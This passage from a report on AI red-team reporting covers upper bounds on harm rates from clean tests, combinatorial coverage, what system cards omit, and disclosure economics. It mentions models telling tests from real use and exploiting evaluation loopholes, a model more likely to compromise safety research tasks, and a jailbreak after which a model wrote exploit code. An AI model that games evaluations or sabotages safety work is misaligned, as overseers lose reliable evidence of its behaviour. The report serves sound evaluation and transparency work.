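The contrast also looks larger than it has to because the figure of 4,400 comes from comparing two close harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. If the acceptable model never produced the harm at all, about 2,200 clean prompts would shift belief as much as the failed campaign.

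The argument also depends on counting trials correctly. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different operator to start again with no shared notes. Using n = 100 for the first campaign in the upper-bound formula would give a bound of about 3%, which the evidence would not support.

### Eight combinations out of 180

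The pharmacy's dosing tests found failures, so a second hypothetical exercise with only clean results is a simpler example. A bank tests an assistant for six risk areas: help with fraud, leaks of customer data, harmful debt advice, discriminatory answers, false statements about fees, and harmful replies to customers in crisis. The bank's customers use English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog, and can send text, images or audio through a chat app or a programming interface. That makes 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations.

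The testers use only the chat app and never get to customers in crisis. The table shows their attempts in the other five areas.

| Risk area | English text | Spanish text | English images | Spanish images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 400 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Leaks of customer data | 400 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful debt advice | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discriminatory answers | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
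| False statements about fees | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 2,140 attempts are clean. If they were also independent and representative, each tested combination would have its own upper bound.

| Attempts in each combination | Number of combinations | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 0.75% |
| 60 | 2 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 172 | None |

The formula gives no bound on the harm rates of the 172 untested combinations. As far as this exercise shows, those rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

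The bank could truthfully report that it tested "five risk areas, two languages and two modalities". A reader who multiplied those numbers would expect 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations in the chat app, but the testers tried eight. The 12 they did not try were three risk areas in Spanish text, four with English images and all five with Spanish images.

If the bank pools its results, zero harmful outputs in 2,140 attempts give a bound of 0.14%, but that bound applies only to the average over this particular mix of attempts, 93% of which were in English text. Suppose image prompts about fraud produced harmful output 10% of the time and no other prompts ever did. The average over the mix would be only 0.09%, which is below the bound, and there would be about a 12% chance that none of the 20 image attempts produced harmful output.

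Separate bounds for separate groups are normal practice in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or gender. However, confidence that all eight 95% bounds hold at once is lower than confidence in any one of them. If the bank wants 95% confidence in all eight together, it can divide the 5% error allowance by eight, which raises the bounds to about 1.3%, 8.1% and 22.4%.

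### Listing dimensions and covering combinations

Software testers use combinatorial coverage to distinguish covering combinations from only listing dimensions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid value combinations of a given size that appear in a test set. The bank's coverage depends heavily on how many values are in each combination.

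| What the bank counts | Example | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | Spanish | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Pairs | Spanish with images | 25 of 91 (27%) |
| Groups of three | Fraud, Spanish and images | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| Full combinations | Fraud, Spanish, images and the chat app | 8 of 180 (4%) |

A list of dimensions gives only the first row. The full-combination figure is the most informative of the four, but it is the same whether testers made 20 attempts or 400, so the bank also needs to give the number of attempts.

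Testing all 180 combinations may be impractical. Covering every pair is a common compromise because, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains, interactions between a few parameters account for most software failures. The bank would need at least 30 combinations for this, because it has 6 × 5 = 30 pairings of risk area and language.

It is less clear whether pairs are enough for AI systems. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They degraded the image in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and the question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, and tried all 400 pairings. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question contained errors, but answered "Brown" when both were true.

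For two of the models, both Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed every separate test failed at least one of the 400 pairings. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers to those pairings were wrong, so an average would have hidden how many questions were affected. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% occurred again, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

The study also compared ways of choosing 25 pairings to test. Sets designed to cover every pair of settings found 53–57% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, while choosing the strongest degradations first found 65–68%. The study measured wrong answers, not harmful ones, and the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Even so, a team that covers the pairs well may miss failures.

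### When one combination can inform another

A failure is usually a stronger reason to test elsewhere than a clean result is to stop testing. If a trick in English gets the bank's assistant to help with fraud, the testers should also try it in Spanish and through the programming interface. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 behaviours they tested and to several families of models, although participants reused successful attacks, which may have inflated that result.

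Past results can also help testers decide where to test first. Wan and Wang ranked the pairings by how often other models had failed them. Testing the first 25 in that order found about 80% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, more than any method that did not use past results. The bank could use failures from its previous assistant to choose the next 30 combinations to test. But it still could not put a bound on failures in a combination it hasn't tested, even one ranked near the bottom.

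A clean result can reasonably support a judgement about an untested combination when three things are true:

- The two combinations differ in only one respect, and the team can explain why that difference should not matter.
- Earlier tests of the same system found similar harm rates on both sides of that difference.
- The team has made at least some attempts in the new combination, and they agree with the prediction.

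The bank's best candidate is fraud in English text through the programming interface, provided requests there go through the same model version, system prompt and filters as in the chat app. Even then, the studies of deployment surfaces described earlier give reason for caution. If the bank made 60 clean attempts there, the bound would be 4.9%. Adding the 400 attempts from the chat app would lower it to about 0.65%, but the bank would have to assume, and state, that both surfaces have the same harm rate.

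Its weakest candidate is debt advice with Spanish images, because the testers tried neither Spanish nor images for that risk.

Passing the hardest test also doesn't guarantee that a system will pass easier ones. Wan and Wang selected the questions that had passed every separate test and all 25 pairings at maximum strength. For the Qwen models, 11–14% of these questions still failed at some other pairing. One reason is that a more heavily garbled question may not contain the errors from the milder version. Similarly, the bank's assistant might resist an elaborate fraud attempt but give in to a simple one.

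## What published reports state and leave out

In the reports that reviewers have examined, developers describe many of the tests they ran but often omit settings, attempt counts and whole risk areas. No one appears to have published a count of how many red-team reports include a coverage statement, so the claim that few do is based on reviews of AI evaluation in general and close readings of a few reports.

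### Missing settings and attempt counts

The largest review, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers benchmarks, not red-teaming. It collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (the total is given as both 101,843 and 101,955). It sorts these into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one scoring rule, and checks whether each entry includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

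At least one of those settings was missing from 96.5% of the entries. The limit on reply length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the researchers also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on each run, and found neither in any entry. A score is hard to interpret without those limits, since the models in AISI's simulated network attack got further when they could use more tokens.

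Developers left out more than independent evaluators did. In the 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the independent evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave 0.0%. Documentation of the benchmarks themselves was also sparse, with a median score of 10.7% when Reuel and colleagues checked it against 28 fields such as intended uses and known limitations.

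These figures may overstate how much evaluators leave out, because the researchers gathered results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions. They may have missed a temperature setting that a developer reported only in a PDF. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record, so some of the others may have good documentation that the score does not reflect. Still, anyone who compares models through those public sources will face the same gaps.

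Reading whole reports avoids that problem. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) read three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each report against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

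Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met any of the remaining seven. For example, none included a sample question or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Coverage varied by test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

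Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports from that time may have been worse. STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, and none of its criteria require a report to state which languages or deployment surfaces the evaluators left untested, so even a report with a perfect score could lack a coverage statement.

One of their examples shows why readers need to know how a test's format limits its results. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so nobody had hidden anything. But readers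 who saw the two equal scores had no warning that this version might be too easy to separate the models.

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models comes closest to measuring how developers report red-team results. Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information on clustering that readers would need to interpret such a result.

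A report can give exact numbers and omit the most useful rate. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic collected five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. A company deploying the model would want the rate per response because its users receive individual responses.

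### Risk areas that developers do not mention

In a 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, summarised what eight developers had published about their safety evaluations in four risk areas. Fifteen of the 32 entries contain the words "Not Mentioned".

| Risk area | Models with the entry "Not Mentioned" |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max |
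| Cyberattacks | DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max |
| AI systems doing AI research by themselves | Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max |
| Scheming and misalignment, such as deceiving users | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max |

Three of these models, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They account for 10 of the 15 entries. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good reporting is especially important for open-weight models because a developer often can't reverse a release.

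A developer may have tested for a risk that a report doesn't mention. According to the Future of Life Institute, GLM-4.6's developer, Z.ai, ran its final safety evaluations on the version it released, but the model's entry on biological and chemical risk includes nothing about what those evaluations covered.

Developers may mention a risk but disclose little about how they tested for it. Meta stated that it had used expert-designed evaluations to test whether Llama 4 could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, but it did not disclose their scope or methods. Google disclosed more about its tests on AI research. It ran five tests from a set called RE-Bench on Gemini 2.5 Pro and explained that it left out the other two because they needed internet access, which raised security concerns.

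The Institute also reports that Anthropic ran no evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its report does not make clear whether Anthropic said this or the Institute inferred it because the system card described only biological tests. If the Institute inferred it, the claim could be wrong, because Anthropic could have run chemical tests without describing them in the card.

### What "rarely" rests on

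Neither these reviews nor research on red-teaming itself has counted coverage statements in red-team reports. Feffer and colleagues (2026) found that some organisations published their red-team instructions in full while others withheld them, in some cases to prevent misuse. Their paper does not give the number in each group.

This evidence suggests that full coverage statements are uncommon, but nobody has measured how uncommon. Some developers may list exclusions in documents that reviewers didn't examine, or share them privately with regulators and customers. Practice may also have improved since spring 2025, when the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored were published. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

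A detailed report can still be hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula assessed how open and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because some depended on internal testing tools or on configurations unavailable through the public API. It also said that such practices are common across the industry.

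Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data. Simula also criticizes Anthropic for reporting "quietly beneath a reassuring headline" that independent testing had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

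Simula also criticized a safeguard Anthropic had added that reduces a model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. If an outside tester got a weak answer to a dangerous question, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguard had held it back. Their report would need to list that uncertainty as a limitation, which they could do only if they knew the safeguard existed.

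### One card read against the five fields

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has only seven pages before its references, so it is easy to check against all five fields. It covers two deployment surfaces: an API for businesses and the consumer applications, which xAI calls Grok 4 Web. xAI last updated the card in August 2025, so it shows how one developer reported its testing then and does not necessarily reflect xAI's current practice.

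The table covers both the adversarial tests in the card, such as jailbreaks, and the ordinary benchmarks. "Not mentioned" means the card has no information on the point, so xAI may still have run the test.

| Field | Tested | Said to be untested | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Help with serious crimes, misuse and hijacking of agents (pp. 2–3); deception, sycophancy, political bias (p. 4); biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion (pp. 5–6) | Radiological and nuclear capabilities (p. 2; reasons on p. 7) | Any test of power-seeking, which xAI lists as a concern (pp. 2, 4) |
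| Languages | English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, for refusals (p. 2) | None | All other languages; the languages used in the other tests |
| Modalities | Text (p. 5) | Questions with images, in the tests of weapons knowledge (p. 5; no reason) | Images and voice in the refusal and jailbreak tests |
| Deployment surfaces | API on 15 measures; Web on six of them (pp. 3, 5–6) | Jailbreaks through the system prompt on Web (p. 2; with reason) | Why eight other measures have no Web result |
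| Known limitations | Not applicable | Stated: a high knowledge score does not necessarily mean more risk (p. 6) | Checks on the translations; the accuracy of the model that graded refusals |

xAI translated a set of harmful requests into six languages, making thousands of requests in total, and reports that the proportion Grok 4 answered was 0.00 when no jailbreak was used. xAI lists the languages, so a company with Arabic-speaking users can see that it tested refusals in Arabic. But it does not explain why it chose those six or give separate results for each.

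That 0.00 is rounded, so Grok 4 may have answered some of the requests. If it had answered nine out of 2,000, for example, the rate would still round to 0.00. The average could also hide a problem in one language. If xAI divided the requests equally among the six languages, the model could have answered almost 3% of those in Arabic and none in the others without changing the published figure.

### Exclusions with reasons and without

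The clearest exclusion in the Grok 4 card is radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI says it did not test the model's capabilities in this area because governments closely monitor nuclear materials and restrict the relevant information, which makes that information less likely to appear in the training data. xAI also cites its system prompt, which it relies on to make the model refuse such requests.

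xAI's reasons are more useful than silence because a specialist can challenge them. xAI could have checked what the model learned from its training data by asking it questions. The point about monitoring, as xAI states it, concerns the materials for nuclear weapons and does little to explain why xAI left out radiological materials. Testing was possible, since the Future of Life Institute reports that Google had experts question Gemini 2.5 Pro on nuclear and radiological topics. The Institute's entry for Grok 4 does not mention xAI's exclusion, so a reader who relied on that entry would miss it.

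xAI's reason for leaving out one kind of jailbreak on Grok 4 Web is easier to accept. The attack places instructions in the system prompt, and users of Grok 4 Web can't write their own system prompts.

Eight other measures have results for the API but none for Web, and xAI does not explain why. They include hijacking, deception and how often the model completes harmful tasks as an agent. Results elsewhere in the card suggest that the model can behave differently on the two surfaces, since Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology test through the API and 71% on Web. xAI also notes that Grok 4 runs on the social network X, but does not say whether the Web results apply there.

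xAI used only text questions in its tests of biological and chemical knowledge. It reports that human experts scored 22.1% on the virology test, well below Grok 4, but does not say whether they answered the same text-only questions, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

A reader could also overestimate what the refusal tests covered. In the card, xAI lists self-harm among the requests that its safeguards should refuse, but it describes the test requests as covering crimes against people, property and society. If the pharmacy had built its assistant on Grok 4 and relied on xAI to handle replies to suicidal customers, it could not have confirmed from this card that xAI had tested those replies.

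In the card, xAI also reports that third-party testing showed Grok 4 was less capable than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. The card doesn't name the third party or describe the tests, so readers can't tell what the testers left out.

### Limits stated next to the results

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra explains several limits where readers need them. Before the jailbreak results, it notes that OpenAI attacked the model without the product's safeguards, such as classifiers, and so measured only one layer of protection. It also warns that error rates from the tests with difficult conversations drawn from real use do not represent average traffic. OpenAI tested image input with harmful requests that combined text and images.

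OpenAI also reports some results by number of attempts. In one test, an automated attacker adapts over several turns of conversation, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Readers can see how the results change as the attacker gets more attempts. In another test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which reduces the risk that the model had only learned to resist one familiar attacker.

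The card also explains one exclusion. OpenAI dropped two older tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override an AI system's instructions, because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning nearly every model did well. That is a sensible reason to stop using a test to compare models. However, a saturated test can still show that a new model has become worse, so a reader might ask whether OpenAI ran the old tests one last time.

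OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and had listed six changes to it by 29 September. One revised results after OpenAI found that it had misconfigured a health test. Another, made six days after publication, added the caveat described earlier about its alignment tests. The last added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. The change log is dated, so readers can tell which information was available when.

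In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers learn more from the changed rating than they would from a caveat added to the old one, because they can see how much weight Anthropic gave the uncertainty.

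Analyses of individual cards go out of date within months. According to TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google added three models to its Gemini 4 line in that month. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A developer that describes two such products in one card needs to specify which one each test used.

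### What independent evaluators admit

Independent evaluators can be more direct about gaps. AISI, for example, disclosed the faulty task instructions, open internet access and disabled filters that affected its cybersecurity tests. Organisers can also make gaps easier to spot by describing an exercise narrowly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a red-teaming challenge in Singapore as covering multilingual and multicultural bias in nine countries and languages, so readers would not assume that it also tested privacy or weapons risks.

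Academic researchers now often describe the limits of their own work. *What Limits Us?* (2026) classifies the limitations that researchers report in papers on language technology. Among statements about a study's scope, the share that limited the study to particular model sizes or families rose from 1.3% (one statement) in 2020 to 17.5% (1,097 statements) in 2025. A separate category covers statements about languages, such as that the researchers tested only English. The trend shows that many researchers can state an exclusion in one sentence, but we can infer little from it about system cards, because companies may have commercial reasons to be less open.

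The limitations section of *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) is a good example for red-teamers. The study tested whether language models, including the Swiss model Apertus 8B, disclosed information they should have kept private. The section states that language models, not people, judged the replies. The researchers checked the prompts in different languages by having a language model translate them back, and no native speakers reviewed them. The prompts in Romansh and Swiss German received the lowest scores for naturalness, so comparisons involving those languages are less reliable.

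Most of Apertus 8B's direct leaks occurred with a rule written in Italian, and rewording the test did not stop them. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the language or the rule itself was responsible. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether outside safeguards, such as access controls or limits on tools, would have prevented the leaks. A company can address both gaps by testing the same rule in another language and repeating the attacks on its finished product.

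Unlike the nine documents in Kaur's review, the study also reports how much its attempts overlap. The experiments used 896 pairs of prompts, but *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* estimates that they provide only about as much information as 60 independent pairs, or 40 for Apertus 8B. If no pair had produced a leak, treating all 896 as independent would have given an upper bound of about 0.33% on the leak rate, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent pairs.

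## How readers take partial testing for full assurance

A series of true statements can lead a reader to believe, falsely, that a system is safe. Testers examine part of the system and find few problems, the report gives totals without listing what was excluded, and a summary drops any remaining caveats. In laboratory experiments, many people did not treat missing information as bad news, although economic theory predicts that they would.

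### From a clean test to a claim of safety

The bank in the earlier example had 180 combinations to test. Its testers made 2,140 attempts in eight of them, all through the chat app, and got no harmful output. The table shows how that result could reach a debt charity deciding whether to recommend the assistant to Arabic speakers.

| Document | Wording | What its readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' log | Every attempt, with its risk area, language, modality and surface | Nothing, if they compare the log with the list of 180 combinations |
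| Report | "No harmful output in 2,140 attempts across five risk areas, two languages and two modalities" | Nobody tested customers in crisis, Arabic, Hindi, Tagalog, audio or the programming interface |
| Press release | "Our assistant withstood more than 2,000 red-team attacks" | The result applies to particular risks, languages and modalities |
| Charity's note to its advisers | "The assistant passed its safety tests and is safe to recommend" | No attempt was in Arabic, and 93% were in English text |

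The report and the press release are both accurate, and their writers may not have meant to mislead anyone. The report's author gave the headline figures, and the press officer had room for one sentence. But because the report left out the exclusions, the press officer would have had to ask the testers in order to include them.

The two omissions affect the charity differently. Someone who reads "two languages" in the report can ask which two. The press release doesn't indicate that language was a limit, so its readers are less likely to ask.

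The charity then goes from "withstood more than 2,000 attacks" to "safe to recommend," which turns a report of what happened when particular people tried particular prompts into a prediction about everyone who will use the assistant. That prediction would go too far even for English text, because the assistant could pass every test there and still cause harm at a low rate.

### Two cases from 2025 and 2026

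No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to document every step of this process. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 comes closest, because Microsoft described its own red-team result both with and without a condition.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes two Microsoft statements about GPT-5. One compared the model favourably with earlier OpenAI models "against several modes of attack", including malware generation and the automation of fraud and scams. In the other, from a 7 August blog post, Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, said the red team had found GPT-5 to have "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model".

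Only readers of the first version had reason to think that the result was limited to certain modes of attack, and so to ask which ones Microsoft had left out. The shorter version may have come first, though, in which case Microsoft added the condition later.

Both versions compare GPT-5 with other OpenAI models, and a model can be among the safest in its family and still fail often. Neither version specifies which GPT-5 model the red team attacked. OpenAI's system card focuses on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main and puts evaluations of the other models in an appendix. OpenAI also decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety policy, a warning that anyone relying on Microsoft's summary would have missed.

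An outside tester reached a very different conclusion. CyberScoop quotes Gojsalic, whose team expected GPT-5 to do well in its scan because of the benchmark results OpenAI had presented. He called the scan's results "terrible" and said the model was on a par with some open-source models, or worse. Both findings could be correct, since the two teams may have used different attacks.

A public statement can also keep the conditions attached to a test result. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that government, private and internal teams had red-teamed Fable's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total" and that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak",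 meaning a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a narrower bypass. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Amazon researchers got past the safeguards, and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Many less capable models could find the same flaws.

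Anthropic's claim was consistent with that bypass only because of the word "universal". A summary that shortened it to "no jailbreak found" would have been false. The Decoder kept the word, along with Anthropic's admission that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. The total of "thousands of hours" is less useful, because it combines every team's time and doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular kind of attack.

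### Why silence should worry readers

Separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom suggest that buyers should assume the worst when a seller withholds information.

Suppose many companies each know their product's safety score, a whole number from 1 to 10, with every score equally common. A company can publish its score or withhold it, but can't lie. If they all kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 5.5, so every company with a 6 or more would gain by publishing. The average among the rest would then be 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would publish too. That would lower the average to 2, and companies with a 3 would publish. Companies with a 2 would then publish, because readers would otherwise assume the remaining average of 1.5. Only companies with a 1 would still be silent, and readers would know that silence meant a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

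If readers of red-team reports treated missing results as failures, a company would gain nothing by leaving out what it hadn't tested. The charity would count the missing Arabic result as a failure, and the bank would hurry to test Arabic and publish the result.

The argument works only if readers know that the company has the information, publishing it is cheap, and readers understand what is published. Economists have studied several reasons why companies might still keep quiet, including the cost of disclosure, the risk of lawsuits and an incentive not to find out how good a product is. The last reason matters most here, because a bank that never tests its AI system in Arabic has no bad Arabic results to withhold.

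A company knows whether it ran a test, and it usually wants to publish good results. Suppose 100 companies sell voice assistants: 45 tested voice and got good results, 15 tested it and got bad results, and 40 never tested it. Only the 45 with good results mention voice in their reports. A reader who ignores this pattern would give a company whose report omits voice a 45% chance of having good results, when the true chance is zero.

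*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes this mistake in games where a sender has several attributes to disclose. A receiver who doesn't account for how the sender selected what to show will be naive about what is missing. A red-team report covers many risks, languages and modalities, so its writer has plenty to select from.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete.

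Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information, so senders could benefit from withholding it. Senders seem to have known this, since how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions accurately.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) then removed the option of staying silent. In each round, the sender saw a whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how complicated to make the report. It could range from the number itself to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then guessed the original number. Senders did better when the guess was high, and receivers did better when it was accurate.

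According to the theory, every sender with a number above 1 should have used the simple version, because receivers would take a complicated report as a sign of a low number. But senders used reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time, even in the second half of the rounds. They increasingly used these short reports when their number was 8 or higher, and reports of 15 or more numbers when it was 3 or lower. When their number was in between, they used the long reports about a third of the time.

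Senders with low and middling numbers benefited from long reports, because receivers guessed too high. In the main sessions, receivers learned the true number after every round, yet they still guessed too high in the second half. Feedback helped receivers less with complex reports than it had when senders stayed silent.

Jin and colleagues measured two possible causes of the high guesses. About 12.6% of the players seemed naive about why senders used complicated reports, because they overestimated the average number behind them. A larger group, 33.8%, were overconfident, thinking they had done better on a maths test than they had. The more naive or overconfident the receivers were, the further their guesses overshot. In a statistical model of the game, naivety alone did not explain the high guesses for middling numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together did.

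These players were guessing numbers in a laboratory, so people who judge safety reports at work may behave differently. An experienced regulator, for example, may know which omissions tend to be a bad sign. But readers of AI reports rarely get the quick feedback that players got after each round. If the bank's assistant gives bad advice in Arabic, the charity may not find out for months, or ever, which makes its position more like that of the players who got no repeated feedback.

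No one appears to have tested whether regulators, buyers or engineers draw different conclusions from a red-team report when its exclusions are left out. The laboratory results make it plausible that readers mistake partial testing for full assurance, but we can't use them to estimate how many readers of AI reports do.

### Two warnings about AI testing

The bank's first step, the clean test, can mislead readers even if nobody shortens the report. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". A combination marked "tested" may therefore deserve less confidence than the number of attempts suggests.

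Some developers have treated inconclusive tests as a reason for caution. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The bank's press release encourages the opposite response, because its readers don't know that any uncertainty remains.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government that mistakes an untested risk for a tested one may wait without realising the danger.

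Feffer and colleagues (2024) warn that when reports are thin and follow-up is vague, red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". A company could then cite the fact that it red-teamed a model as assurance, without explaining what it found or fixed. None of the six exercises they studied led to a decision not to release the model, although the developers may have fixed the problems that testers found.

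Policy texts can also encourage readers to take partial testing for full assurance. The October 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer and colleagues point out that its definition left open which risks red-teaming should catch, who should take part and how to report the results. A company could therefore have called very different exercises red-teaming.

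Feffer and colleagues' harshest judgement is that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They acknowledge that companies may be doing effective work in private. They based the judgement on public reports, research papers and comments sent to NIST, and did not measure what regulators believed after reading a report.

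### Experts who already know that testing is partial

An expert might object that nobody who works in AI testing thinks an exercise covers everything. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues (2024) studied offer some support for this, since the red teams seemed aware that they would not explore all of a model's risks.

Even readers who know that a test has gaps may not know where they are. An engineer advising the charity may correctly assume that the bank tested only a small part of its assistant, but she can't tell from "two languages" whether Arabic was one of them. Without a list of exclusions, she has to distrust every area equally or guess which ones were tested.

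The word "red-teaming" won't help a reader guess what an exercise covered. Feffer and colleagues found that companies with experience of red-teaming were among those that asked NIST, in public comments, for concrete guidance on it. They also suspect that red-teaming is more subjective and exploratory than many outsiders realise.

Partial testing can mislead specialists too. Gojsalic expected GPT-5 to do well in his team's scan because of results from other tests, and was surprised when it didn't. This is only one case, and repeated surprises like it may be what makes experts sceptical. The evidence on experts is otherwise thin. In a survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents from AI developers, universities and civil society agreed that leading AI developers should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. This shows that people in the field value red-teaming,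 but not how they interpret a report that doesn't say what was left untested.

### Readers who skip long caveats

Another objection is that coverage statements will do no good because people don't read caveats. This objection has stronger evidence behind it. In *Complex Disclosure*, receivers misjudged the long reports even though the reports contained everything they needed. People make similar mistakes with their own money. Jin and colleagues (2018) cite a study of 23,894 employees at a US company who chose between health plans that differed only in price and in how they split costs. Most chose a plan that was worse than another on offer, and their extra spending equaled 24% of their chosen plans' premiums.

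Long documents can also hide bad news. US public companies' annual reports grew from an average of roughly 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and General Electric's for 2014 ran to 257 pages. If the bank put "we did not test Arabic" on page 190 of an appendix, the charity would be little better off than if the bank had left it out.

This is a good argument against long, complicated caveats, but it does not justify silence. A short report worked well in the experiment because the receiver only had to read the number. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found, in a model and an experiment, that rules requiring precise messages improved communication and left naive receivers better off. They see their results as relevant to how people disclose research findings, among other things. For example, "We did not test Arabic" is shorter and more precise than "performance may vary across languages".

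Feffer and colleagues (2024) want reports to name the main untested risks, but they accept that releasing all the data from an exercise could overwhelm readers.

Requiring a short statement could, however, narrow what developers test. Research on mandatory disclosure suggests that companies may focus on what they have to report and neglect the rest. For example, if regulators required developers to list untested languages but not untested deployment surfaces, some developers might add a few Arabic prompts and never test the programming interface.

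Nobody appears to have tested whether a short list of exclusions changes what readers of AI reports believe. Researchers could give each buyer one of three versions of the bank's report. The first would give only the totals, the second would add one sentence listing the exclusions, and the third would put the same exclusions in a long appendix instead. The researchers could then ask the buyers whether the bank had tested its assistant in Arabic.

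## Writing a coverage statement and checking one

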